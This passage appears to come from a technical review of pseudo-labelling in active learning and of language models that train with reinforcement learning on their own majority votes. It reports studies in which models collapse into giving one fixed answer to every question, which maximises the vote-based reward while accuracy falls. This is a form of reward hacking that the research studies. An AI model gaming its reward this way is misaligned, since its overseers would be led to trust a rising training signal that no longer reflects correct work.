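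With BERT, an older language model, VERIPS and NeST raised the score on the encyclopedia entries from 0.619 to over 0.9, but neither method accepted any pseudo-labels there. Something else in their training procedures must explain the improvement.

With SetFit, HAST accepted about 9,200 pseudo-labels per round on the news data under another query rule, so the wrong ones would outnumber the human labels if more than 1.4% were wrong. Its weights don't prevent these errors from mattering, because its formula gives each pseudo-label between about 0.27 and 1 times the weight of a human label, with the highest weights going to classes with few pseudo-labels. On the question types, where the classes are uneven, removing the weights raised the score from 0.691 to 0.785. The same weighted configuration had scored 0.773 in the main experiment, so differences of a few points on that dataset mean little.

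Schröder and Heyer also replaced some human labels with random wrong ones and found that HAST's performance dropped little at an error rate of 20%. Those errors were independent, so the test doesn't show what happens when the model consistently confuses the same two topics.

The other study dealt with pools that contain outliers, meaning images of things that belong to none of the classes of interest. Stojnić, Laskar and Tolias (2023), in *Training Ensembles with Inliers and Outliers for Semi-supervised Active Learning*, wanted to classify 25 kinds of animal, mostly dog breeds, and mixed in images from 700 other categories. They added "outlier" as a 26th class. Five networks learned from the human labels, and their averaged probabilities gave every image in the pool a pseudo-label with the weight

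w = 1 − H / ln 26

where H is the entropy of the averaged prediction. There is no threshold, so uncertain labels also enter training at a lower weight. The reduction is small when the networks hesitate between only two classes. An even split between two breeds has an entropy of 0.69 and a weight of 0.79, while a prediction with 99% on one class has a weight of about 0.97.

When half the pool consisted of outliers, accuracy after ten rounds was 73.1% with pseudo-labels and 66.2% without. When 90% were outliers, the figures were 65.2% and 62.1%. Pseudo-labels raised average accuracy in every round after the start, at all six outlier rates. Stojnić and colleagues found that the pseudo-labels became more accurate as the number of networks increased, and they consider this the main source of the gain. Weighting the pseudo-labels helped only when a single network did the labelling. With five networks,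 giving every pseudo-label full weight worked equally well.

People labelled the images on which the five networks disagreed most. This directs human effort to errors that only some of the networks make. All five start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same human labels, so they may still share mistakes that neither the averaging nor the queries would expose.

The results of these studies differ from those of the digit experiments on how much the choice of queries matters. HAST scored 0.886 on news topics with its uncertainty-based queries and 0.885 with random ones, and on film reviews random queries did better. A likely reason is that a random sample of 130 texts covers four equally common news topics well. Gilhuber's review of earlier work describes a similar split, with some researchers seeing little benefit from active learning once training used unlabelled data and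 others finding it especially useful when classes were uneven.

### Dividing one example between people and the model

When an example needs many labels, a person may have to supply only some of them. *A Confidence-based Acquisition Model for Self-supervised Active Learning and Label Correction* (Van Niekerk, Geishauser and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to conversations with a booking service, where a model must record what the user wants at every turn, such as a restaurant's price range or a train's arrival time. In the paper's method, CAMEL, people label the items on which the model has low confidence, and the model labels the rest of the conversation.

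The confidence comes from a small second model that learns to predict whether an answer is right, using the answer's probability and two measures of uncertainty. On the booking conversations, its expected calibration error was 9.7%, compared with 17.2% for a standard uncertainty score.

CAMEL used 16% of the labels to reach 95% of the performance of training on all of them. This reduced labelling but not reading, since CAMEL needed as many conversations as the other methods did. Van Niekerk and colleagues don't report the share of wrong self-labels on the conversations, but a translation experiment provides an indirect check. For each number of translated sentences, a version that labelled its confident words itself performed about as well as one in which the annotator supplied every word. If the self-labels had often been wrong, the self-labelling version should have performed worse. The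 "annotator" was a larger translation model, so the comparison shows only that the self-labels were about as useful as that model's output.

When the same self-labelling used the standard uncertainty score, the system needed more sentences to reach the same quality. Van Niekerk and colleagues suspect that the system mislabelled difficult examples.

CAMEL also has a step that corrects human labels, but not pseudo-labels. It finds human labels that look unreliable, estimates how likely the model's own answer is to be right, and substitutes that answer if it seems more reliable. In one conversation, the user asked to arrive by 21:30, but the stored label was 21:20. CAMEL gave that label 1% confidence and replaced it with 21:30, which had 83% confidence.

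The timing of label correction made a large difference. Van Niekerk and colleagues scored models on a hand-checked test set, counting a turn as correct only if every item was right. Without correction, the model scored 61.6%. When the final model corrected the labels after active learning, a model trained on them scored 63.4%. When the current model corrected the labels during the active learning loop, the score fell to 37.3%.

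Active learning is designed to have people label the items that are hardest for the model. Replacing their labels with the model's own therefore puts pseudo-labels on the items where the model is least reliable.

### Labels from neighbours instead of the model

Errors persist through feedback when a model labels its own training data. In *Should Pseudo-Labels Share Mini-Batches with Labeled Examples?*, Zhang and Virtanen (2026) avoid this in a study of sound recordings. A fixed, pretrained network turns each recording into a list of numbers, so that similar sounds lie close together. The pseudo-labels come from the distances between recordings, not from the classifier being trained.

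A recording gets the pseudo-label c if

d₂ < ρ · d₀

where d₂ is the distance to the second-nearest recording that a person has labelled c, d₀ is the distance to the nearest one that a person has labelled as not c, and ρ is a strictness setting of at most 1. Requiring two matching neighbours means that a single odd recording can't create a pseudo-label.

Suppose ρ is 1, the two nearest barking dogs are at distances 0.5 and 0.6, and the nearest other sound is at 0.8. The recording is pseudo-labelled "dog bark". If a person then labels a recording at distance 0.55 as a slamming door, d₀ falls to 0.55, which is less than 0.6, and the pseudo-label disappears. One human label can undo a wrong pseudo-label because only human labels count as neighbours. The rule still fails if a whole group of sounds lies close to the wrong class and nobody labels any of them.

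Zhang and Virtanen also fixed the amount of training, at 20 steps per round for 40 rounds. Every pseudo-label in a batch therefore takes the place of a human label. They capped the pseudo-labels' share α of each batch at 40% and increased the weight of the human labels to compensate, so that the expected push on the model's weights is

average push from human labels + α · average push from pseudo-labels

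In a batch of 44 recordings, about 26 have human labels and 18 have pseudo-labels, and each human label has a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The total influence of the pseudo-labels stays at 40% of the human labels' influence, no matter how many pseudo-labels there are.

The comparison covered 240 runs, across two datasets, two pretrained networks, six query rules and ten random starts. The method ranked first in 202 runs against three schedules that used only human labels. The strongest competitor, which samples all human labels equally often, ranked first in 34. The table gives scores averaged over all sizes of the labelled set, and its last column shows a model trained on human labels alone for 10.5 times as many steps.

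| Dataset and pretrained network | Human labels only | With pseudo-labels | Correct pseudo-labels | Human labels only, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSD10K, CLAP | 57.79 | 59.79 | 83.2% | 59.01 |
| BSD10K, PANNs | 50.70 | 50.86 | 75.4% | 52.21 |
| FSD50K, CLAP | 44.40 | 48.95 | 95.2% | 56.16 |
| FSD50K, PANNs | 45.69 | 47.15 | 87.2% | 43.46 |

Three of the four gains were statistically significant. The exception was the 0.17-point gain on BSD10K with PANNs (p = 0.42), the setting with the lowest share of correct pseudo-labels. Runs within a setting share their starting labels and data, so the 202 wins are weaker evidence than 202 independent wins would be. Longer training on human labels alone beat the pseudo-labels in two settings, including FSD50K with CLAP, where the margin was more than 7 points. The gains are therefore clearest for projects that can't train for longer.

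Looser acceptance made the pseudo-labels less accurate but improved the classifier. When ρ rose from 0.6 to 1.0 on BSD10K with CLAP, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 97.1% to 83.2%, while the score rose from 57.97 to 59.79. The score also rose in the other three settings. Zhang and Virtanen suggest that this is because looser acceptance brings more of the pool into training. The results on the repetitive digits are consistent with this, since pseudo-labels that are nearly all correct add little if they resemble examples the model already handles.

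Pseudo-labels helped most with the two uncertainty-based query rules, raising one from 45.28 to 48.68 and the other from 46.20 to 49.64. Both still scored below random queries without pseudo-labels (51.44), so the neighbour labels made up for only part of the loss from poorly chosen queries.

### How far the tests resemble real projects

A simulated annotator costs nothing, never tires, and always answers with the stored label. Real annotators make mistakes, and some may match the model's. After labelling with CAMEL, correcting the labels with a separately trained checker gave no significant improvement. Van Niekerk and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned errors that people commonly make. If people and the model make the same mistake, a new human label confirms the wrong pseudo-label.

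The data are also easier than what most projects work with. Gilhuber and colleagues reviewed 51 papers on active learning for images from 2018 to 2022 and found that 38 used only standard benchmarks. Thirteen combined active learning with training on unlabelled data, and only five of the 51 evaluated that combination under realistic conditions. Their own hard pools are altered versions of a very simple digit dataset, which isolates the effect of imbalance or ambiguity but can't show how large it would be on data such as medical images.

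Thresholds and other settings are often chosen using labels that a real project wouldn't have. Schröder and Heyer note that UST's original experiments used validation sets as large as the training sets, and that another of the older methods used 500 to 1,000 validation labels. Even 500 labels would be almost four times the budget of 130 in their experiments, where UST kept its published settings and did badly with SetFit. Zhang and Virtanen chose their default settings using 1,098 labelled validation recordings, although their active learning loop began with 44. Their method had the best average rank under all nine combinations of settings they tried, but its gain ranged from 0.12 to 2.04 points, so the size of the gain depended mostly on tuning. Gilhuber and colleagues avoided this problem by using no validation set and stopping training when the network fitted 99% of its training labels.

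An average score can also hide a class that the model rarely gets right. FixMatch's 90.3% on the imbalanced digits could result from 99% on nine digits and 12% on the tenth. The text and sound studies reduce this risk on their uneven datasets by weighting every class equally in the score, but a single score still can't show whether one class collapsed while the others improved, as happened with FixMatch on CIFAR-100.

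## Experiments with language models that vote on their own answers

In the loops described so far, language models that labelled questions by majority vote usually then trained on the answers that matched the vote. Since 2025, several research groups have instead used the vote in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reward normally comes from a trusted answer or an automatic test, but these groups base it on the vote, so the loop uses no human labels.

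### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced a method they call test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Each step runs like this:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. The most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Every answer that matches the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0.
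4. The model trains on 32 of the 64 answers.
5. The updated model answers the questions again, so new votes replace the old pseudo-labels.

Training updates the model using the difference between each answer's reward and the average reward for the same question. If 20 of the 32 answers match the pseudo-label, the average is 0.625, so the difference is +0.375 for a matching answer and −0.625 for any other. The algorithm then rescales these differences. If all 32 match, every difference is zero and the question no longer changes the model.

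The method produced large gains in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained the model on one benchmark and tested it on others, its accuracy rose there too. But its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Another model, Mistral-Nemo, fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME 2024, where it was so rarely right that the correct answer would seldom have won a vote.

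### Two ways for a vote to be wrong

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of voting error. In the first, the answer the model would give most often over unlimited attempts is right, but another answer wins because the model made too few attempts. In the second, the answer it would give most often is itself wrong.

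Their analysis assumes that each question has only two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a single attempt is right and m the number of votes. The chance that the winner of the vote differs from the model's favourite is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This shrinks quickly as m grows. With more votes, the winner is therefore more likely to be the favourite, even if the favourite is wrong. The table gives the exact probability of a wrong vote in two cases.

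| Votes | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 15 | 21% | 79% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

Suppose each vote is correct 60% of the time on 700 questions in a pool and 40% of the time on the other 300. With 15 votes per question, about 385 pseudo-labels are wrong, and with 101 votes about 308. The total can't fall below 300 however many votes are used. Going from 15 to 101 votes also raises the number of wrong labels on the 300 harder questions from about 236 to 294.

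Voting works least well for a model that is right 40% of the time when only two answers are possible. In mathematics a model can make many different mistakes, and if the other 60% of attempts are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, the right answer is still the most common and more votes help. Voting fails when enough of the wrong attempts give the same answer to outnumber the right ones.

The votes alone can't distinguish errors caused by too few votes from errors where the model favours a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues point out that a wrong answer with a decisive lead looks just as reliable as a right one. Their training method makes smaller changes on questions where the vote was close, which addresses only the errors from too few votes. It still treats a wrong answer that wins nearly every vote as reliable. The method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations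 of model and benchmark.

### How a favourite becomes unanimous

Suppose a model is trained on a single question with two answers, and it gives the wrong one with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a score that training can change and p starts at 60%. With enough votes the wrong answer always wins, so the average reward for matching the majority is p. The gradient of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is always positive, so training raises p. With a step size of 1, p reaches 66% after one step and 89% after ten.

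True labels would instead raise the right answer from 40% to 52% in two steps, after which the vote would also favour it. On this question, the outcome of voting depends only on whether the model starts above or below 50%.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle in practice. Training rewards a popular wrong answer, and that answer's share of the vote grows over the rounds. Checking with an outside tool can overturn the wrong answer.

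Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, tracked this growth while Qwen2.5-7B trained on AIME 2024. They measured agreement, the share of answers that match the winning answer. Agreement rose much faster under voted labels than under true ones and soon reached its upper limit. Accuracy stopped improving at about step 125. The table compares the final accuracies.

| Benchmark | Before training | Voted labels | True labels |
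|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

Both versions trained on the test questions, so the model with true labels could partly memorise the answers, and its scores are an upper limit. Voted labels produced about two thirds of the gain from true labels on MATH-500, where the model started out strongest, and about a quarter on AIME 2024, where it started out weakest. This fits the analysis of voting errors, since a weaker model's most common answer is wrong more often. Yang and colleagues changed the vote, including by adding a penalty that reduces the influence of questions on which nearly all the answers agree, but the best version raised the AIME score by only 1.5 points.

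### Collapse

In longer runs, voted labels can become harmful. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, with 16 questions per step and 32 answers per question. They measured accuracy on competition problems the model had not trained on. At its best, training on voted labels roughly doubled the starting accuracy with all three training sets. With two of them, MATH and past AIME problems, it essentially matched the best result from training on true labels.

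On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the run trained on voted labels at first improved as fast as the run trained on true labels. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the true-label run's final accuracy, then fell, while the true-label run kept improving slowly. Training on voted labels led to a similar collapse on MATH when it continued for more than two passes through the data.

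The average reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so the model was doing better than ever by the training objective. The distance between its outputs and those of the original model jumped at the same time. Shafayat and colleagues read the answers and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

Giving the same answer to every question is an optimal strategy under this kind of training, because every vote is then unanimous and the model always gets the full reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Training with true labels would reward that answer only on the few problems where it is correct.

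Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping early, at the step with the highest accuracy on a small set of questions with known correct answers. Agreement among the model's answers can't serve as the stopping signal, because it increases during the collapse.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of voting depends heavily on the model. They trained models from the Qwen and Llama families on 1,024 questions from mathematics or science. Voting produced lasting improvement only in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, improved on science for a while but collapsed after 500 steps, as its outputs converged on a single answer. Rewarding answers for the model's certainty, without a vote, led to collapse in every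 setting.

They also made voting work for Llama-3.2-3B, a model on which it had failed, by first training it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 written-out solutions with correct final answers. Reinforcement learning with voted labels then produced substantial gains. It did not when the preparation used only the final solutions, without the reasoning that led to them. Although the voting itself needed no labels, the model had already learned from a large set of solutions with checked answers.

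He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied a wider class of rewards that come from the model itself, including agreement and certainty. They found early gains but limits to how far such training scales, though the rewards remained useful for test-time training on small datasets. Rewards that rely on checks outside the model showed early signs of avoiding these limits. He and colleagues also proposed the Model Collapse Step as an indicator of how much a model can gain from reinforcement learning.

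### Making collapse harder

A model can easily settle on a fixed answer when the answers being rewarded also choose the label. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to separate these roles. The first rewrites each question in different words and uses the vote on one version to reward answers to the other. The second takes the vote from a teacher model, a running average of the model in training that changes more and more slowly. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH.

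| Source of labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Own vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Vote on the rephrased question | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Vote by the slow teacher | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |

Both changes beat the plain vote on three of the four tests and lost slightly on AIME 2024. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also report steadier training. The changes can make collapse harder to reach, but neither removes the incentive for it. A model that answers "0" to every question gives the same answer to the rephrased version, and a slow teacher eventually catches up with its student. Rephrasing also leaves an error in place if the model makes it on both versions of a question.

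### Comparing the updates

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, present evidence that a wrong vote often does very little harm, although the evidence so far suggests that it makes the model worse. They start from a result that is hard to explain if voting only reinforces the answers a model already gives most often. In experiments by Zuo and colleagues, the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, so some wrong majority answers must have become right.

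The proposed explanation is that a model doesn't learn questions one at a time. Each training step adds up the updates from many questions and applies the total to weights that all the questions share. With 128 questions in a batch, a question's own rewards caused only 0.09% of the change in Qwen3-4B's output on that question, and the other 127 questions caused almost all of it. A wrong label on one question therefore matters only if the errors on many questions push the weights in the same direction.

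To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the updates that voted and true labels would produce. They had a model write 16 answers to each of several hundred mathematics questions and computed each answer's gradient, the change in the weights that would make that answer more likely. They could then add up the gradients for the same answers using rewards from either true labels or votes.

The cosine of the angle between two updates measures how well they agree. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. But even two updates from true labels differ if they come from different questions, so a cosine of 1 is too strict a standard. Wilson and colleagues split the questions into halves and measured three cosines:

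- X, between the voted-label update on one half and the true-label update on the other;
- Y, between the true-label updates on the two halves;
- Z, between the voted-label updates on the two halves.

The ratio X/√(YZ) corrects for the randomness in the choice of questions. It estimates what the cosine between the two kinds of update would be with an unlimited number of questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the ratio is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.

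| Model | True against true (Y) | Voted against true (X) | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

On all five models, the update from voted labels pointed in the same direction as the update from true labels, as far as the data could show. In Qwen3-4B's first training batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer but at least one correct attempt. The update from the whole batch of voted labels still moved the model towards the right answer on 82% of them.

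These comparisons leave out questions on which all 16 answers were right or all were wrong (92 of 256 for Qwen3-4B). True labels produce no update on these questions, because every answer has the same reward. Voting still trains the model towards the most common answer, even if all 16 are wrong, so the comparisons omit some of the cases where voting could do the most damage. When Wilson and colleagues added these questions back, the corrected cosine was 0.985, still consistent with 1, but the part of the voted update that pointed away from the true one grew from 0.43 to 0.75 times the true update's length. This part would average out in a very large batch but not in a small one.

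### When wrong labels cancel

Wilson and colleagues derive how large the misdirected part of an update should be. Suppose a share ε of the B questions in a batch have wrong labels, and each wrong label causes an error about as large as the push from a correct label. Let ρ be the average cosine between the correct pushes from different questions and ρ′ the average cosine between the errors. The length of the misdirected part, relative to the true update, is then R, where

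R² = ε · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ′) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

If the errors have nothing in common, ρ′ is 0 and the numerator stays at 1 while the denominator grows with the batch. If they share a direction, the numerator grows too, and R never falls below ε√(ρ′/ρ). The table shows R when 30% of the labels are wrong and ρ is 0.02, about the value Wilson and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B on questions whose majority answer was right.

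| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors (ρ′ = 0) | Shared errors (ρ′ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 |

In a batch of 16, shared errors and unrelated errors do nearly the same damage. In larger batches, shared errors do more damage because they don't cancel out as unrelated errors mostly do.

The errors from real votes were nearly unrelated to one another. At the start of training, the average cosine between true-label pushes was 0.022 on questions where the majority vote was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the errors, the averages were 0.0004 and 0.0002, no higher than with random rewards.

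Wilson and colleagues then corrupted the true labels by reversing the reward for a given share of Qwen3-1.7B's answers. They either chose the answers at random or applied the same rule to every question, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true update.

| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By answer length |
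|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 31% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Randomly reversing a fraction ε of rewards multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε but doesn't change its direction. With 30% of rewards reversed, the update is 40% of its original length on average. The factor 1 − 2ε appears squared in the sample-size rule for random noise. Reversals that depend on answer length favour short answers on every question, so their effects add up. When 31% of rewards are reversed this way, these effects outweigh the true signal, and the update points slightly away from the right direction.

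Rewards with a milder preference across questions lost less. Using a randomly chosen answer as the label, instead of the majority answer, favours frequent answers on every question and gave a corrected cosine of 0.961. A separate model trained to judge answers gave 0.982. Each shortfall is small in one step, but it is in the same direction every time, so it could accumulate over a long run.

The labels also need to be current. At step 20 of a training run with voted labels, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's answers with the majority answers of the original, untrained model. These were right on 33% of questions, against 35% for the current model's votes, but they gave 63% of the true update's strength, compared with 98% for the current votes. Loops that label a pool once and keep the labels risk a similar loss. The slow teacher of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues may too, because its labels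 lag behind the student, though a teacher that keeps updating should lose less than one that never changes.

### True labels still ended ahead

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 26 steps with true labels and again with voted labels, using the same questions in both runs. The resulting models differed, even though the directions at each step were equal. The table gives the gains on MATH-500 after 20 steps, in percentage points.

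| Measure | Voted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | +23.7 | +26.2 |
| Accuracy of the majority of 64 answers | +2.6 | +9.9 |

Voted labels achieved 90% of the gain in single answers but only about a quarter of the gain in majority answers. They mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would already have reached by voting.

The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. Training with voted labels corrected 13 of these but made the majority answer wrong on 3 of the other 68. The model had not trained on any of the 134 problems, so the corrections must have come from what it learned on others. Repeated sampling without training would have changed some answers by chance, but would have produced only about a third as many corrections.

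Doubling the batch size from 256 to 512 questions didn't close the gap, so random errors within each step are unlikely to explain it. Small errors may instead add up across steps. If errors from different steps were unrelated, their sum would grow like a random walk. Over nine steps it grew slightly faster, a statistically significant difference. The average cosine between errors from different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true updates. A shared component this small can hardly matter over nine steps, but nobody knows how it develops over several hundred.

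### How both results can hold

The runs that collapsed were much longer than the run of Wilson and colleagues, and differed from it in other ways too.

| Run with voted labels | Model | Questions per step | Passes through the data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16 | About half of one, at the peak | Decline after 400–600 steps |
| Shafayat and colleagues, MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16 | More than two | Collapse |
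| Rahman and colleagues, science | Qwen2.5-3B | 64 | About 31 | Collapse after 500 steps |
| Wilson and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 256 | About a quarter of one | No collapse in 26 steps |

The most obvious difference between the two studies is run length. The runs of Shafayat and colleagues were also improving over the first 26 steps. In the voted-label run of Wilson and colleagues, the model's text became sharply more random after step 15, a phase they didn't analyse. The collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues wrote nearly random text before it settled on a fixed answer, so the rise in randomness could be an early sign of the same problem, but 26 steps are too few to tell.

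Batch size may matter as much. By step 26, Wilson and colleagues had used about 6,700 questions, roughly as many as Shafayat and colleagues had used when accuracy on DAPO peaked. But Wilson and colleagues had spread them over 52 updates rather than several hundred, and their batches were large enough for unrelated errors to cancel. They estimate that the shared signal outweighs the noise specific to each question only in batches of more than 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model. With a batch of 16, well below that range, a question's own rewards caused about a quarter of the change in one Llama model's output on that question, so a wrong vote could directly strengthen itself.

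Repeating a question gives a wrong answer that wins the vote more chances to be reinforced. Wilson and colleagues list repetition among the conditions under which they expect voting to fail. Repetition can't fully explain the decline on DAPO, which began before the model had seen most of the questions once. The difficulty of DAPO's questions is a more likely cause, since the most common answer to a harder question is more often wrong.

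The gradient study also suggests why collapse comes late and suddenly. At first, the wrong answers that win the vote differ from one question to the next, so their errors cancel. If the model drifts towards one answer that wins on many different questions, the errors all push its updates in the same direction, and every further step strengthens them. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every question. This explanation is an inference, because Wilson and colleagues measured the first 20 or so steps, and no study here measured a model's updates as it collapsed.

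Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen models on 2,048 questions, replacing the true answers to some of them with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. The models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Voting makes the same errors, but its labels change as the model changes, whereas the labels in this experiment stayed fixed. Giving the same answer to every question would therefore have earned almost no reward, so training did not push the models towards doing so.

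Model family explains some of the remaining disagreement. In the same experiment, Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong, and on mathematics Llama fitted the wrong labels almost as quickly as the right ones. Wilson and colleagues compared gradients on two Llama models before training, but they trained only a Qwen model. They note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so a good result on Qwen is weak evidence that the labels are good.

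Llama also has less to gain from this kind of training, even with true labels. In figures that Wilson and colleagues collected from earlier papers, true labels raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 by about 6 points and voted labels by about 5.8. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both raised it by about 35 points. The successes of voted labels therefore come mainly from models that already knew a lot of mathematics, so their wrong votes were usually mixed with many questions they could answer correctly.

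## Experiments that check every pseudo-label against the truth

A majority vote compares a model's answers only with one another, so it accepts any mistake that most of them share. Ground-truth filtering checks each pseudo-label against a trusted answer or test from outside the model, and training uses only the labels that pass.

Anyone who has the trusted answer could train on it directly, but a pseudo-label is still worth having when it contains more than the check does. For example, an answer key may give only the number 18 for an arithmetic problem, while the model writes out the steps that lead to 18. A programmer can write five tests for a function without writing the function. A person can accept or reject the outline of an object in a scan faster than they can draw one. In all these cases the check covers only part of the label, so errors in the rest can pass.

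### Learning from worked solutions

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used this kind of filter to teach a language model to reason. They started with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and with question sets that had answers but no explanations. Each round ran like this:

1. The model read about ten questions with worked solutions, then wrote a solution and an answer for each training question.
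2. The system kept only the solutions whose final answer matched the reference, the trusted answer in the dataset.
3. The original GPT-J trained on those solutions.
4. The newly trained model wrote the solutions for the next round.

They tested the method on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems.

| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Questions used | GSM8K accuracy | Questions used |
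|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | almost none | 3.1% | almost none |
| True answers only | 60.0% | 100% | 5.8% | 100% |
| Filtered solutions | 68.8% | 69.7% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| Filtered solutions, with hints | 72.5% | 86.7% | 10.7% | 28.7% |

The model learned more from its own filtered solutions than from all the true answers, even though the filter discarded three quarters of the GSM8K questions.

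The method approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If x is a question, y its true answer, and r̂ and ŷ the model's solution and answer, the update is the average of

1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r̂ | x)

The first factor is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. A question the model gets wrong therefore contributes nothing, and progress stops once the model can't solve any new training questions.

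Zelikman and colleagues added hints to get past this point. When the model failed a question, they showed it the right answer and asked for a solution that led to it. They then left the hint out of the training data, as if the model had solved the problem unaided. Accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with hints. Without hints, the model learned to add longer numbers only after it could add shorter ones.

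### Removing only the wrong votes

Language models that train on their own majority votes often improve at first and then collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a filter to test whether wrong votes cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on DAPO, the set of mathematics problems on which Shafayat and colleagues' model had collapsed. Each model went through the problems twice and wrote eight answers per question.

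One run used the true answers and another used majority votes. In a third run, a program compared each vote with the true answer and gave the question a weight of zero if the vote was wrong. Every other setting stayed the same.

With unfiltered votes, accuracy rose and then dropped sharply. The share of correct votes had been falling steadily before the drop. With the wrong votes masked, accuracy stayed stable. Wang, Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern with Phi-4-mini, a model from another family, and on a set of logic puzzles.

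Masking removes questions along with their labels, and those questions are probably the harder ones. But the run with true answers included them and scored highest, so their difficulty doesn't explain the collapse. Wrong votes aren't the only source of instability. Training on the logic puzzles was unstable until the researchers added a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point.

### How much damage a wrong vote does

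Masking every wrong vote requires the true answer to every question, and with those answers the votes are unnecessary. Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore asked which questions are most worth a true label when the budget covers only some of them.

As in the earlier voting experiments, training uses each answer's advantage, which is the difference between its reward and the question's average, divided by the standard deviation. The researchers measure the damage of a wrong vote by the distance between the eight advantages it produces and the eight that the true label would produce.

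In one of their examples, the model answers a question eight times. Two answers are 3, two are 4, one is 10, one is 6, and two attempts give no answer. The vote picks 3, but the right answer is 6. Under the vote, the two answers of 3 each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Under the true label, the single 6 gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. The distance between the two lists is

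d = √(2 · 2.11² + 3.22² + 5 · 0.20²) ≈ 4.41

They also relate this distance to the direction of the update. If the gradients of the G answers are equally long and unrelated to one another, the cosine of the angle between the voted update and the true one is

cos θ = 1 − d² / (2G)

With G = 8 and d = 4.41, the cosine is −0.22, so the vote pushes the model slightly away from where the true label would push it.

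The distance depends on how the eight answers are split:

| Answers to a question with a wrong vote | Distance d |
|---|---|
| Five for the wrong winner, three right | 5.66 |
| Five for the wrong winner, one right, two other errors | 4.88 |
| Five for the wrong winner, three other errors | 2.83 |
| All eight for the wrong winner | 0 |

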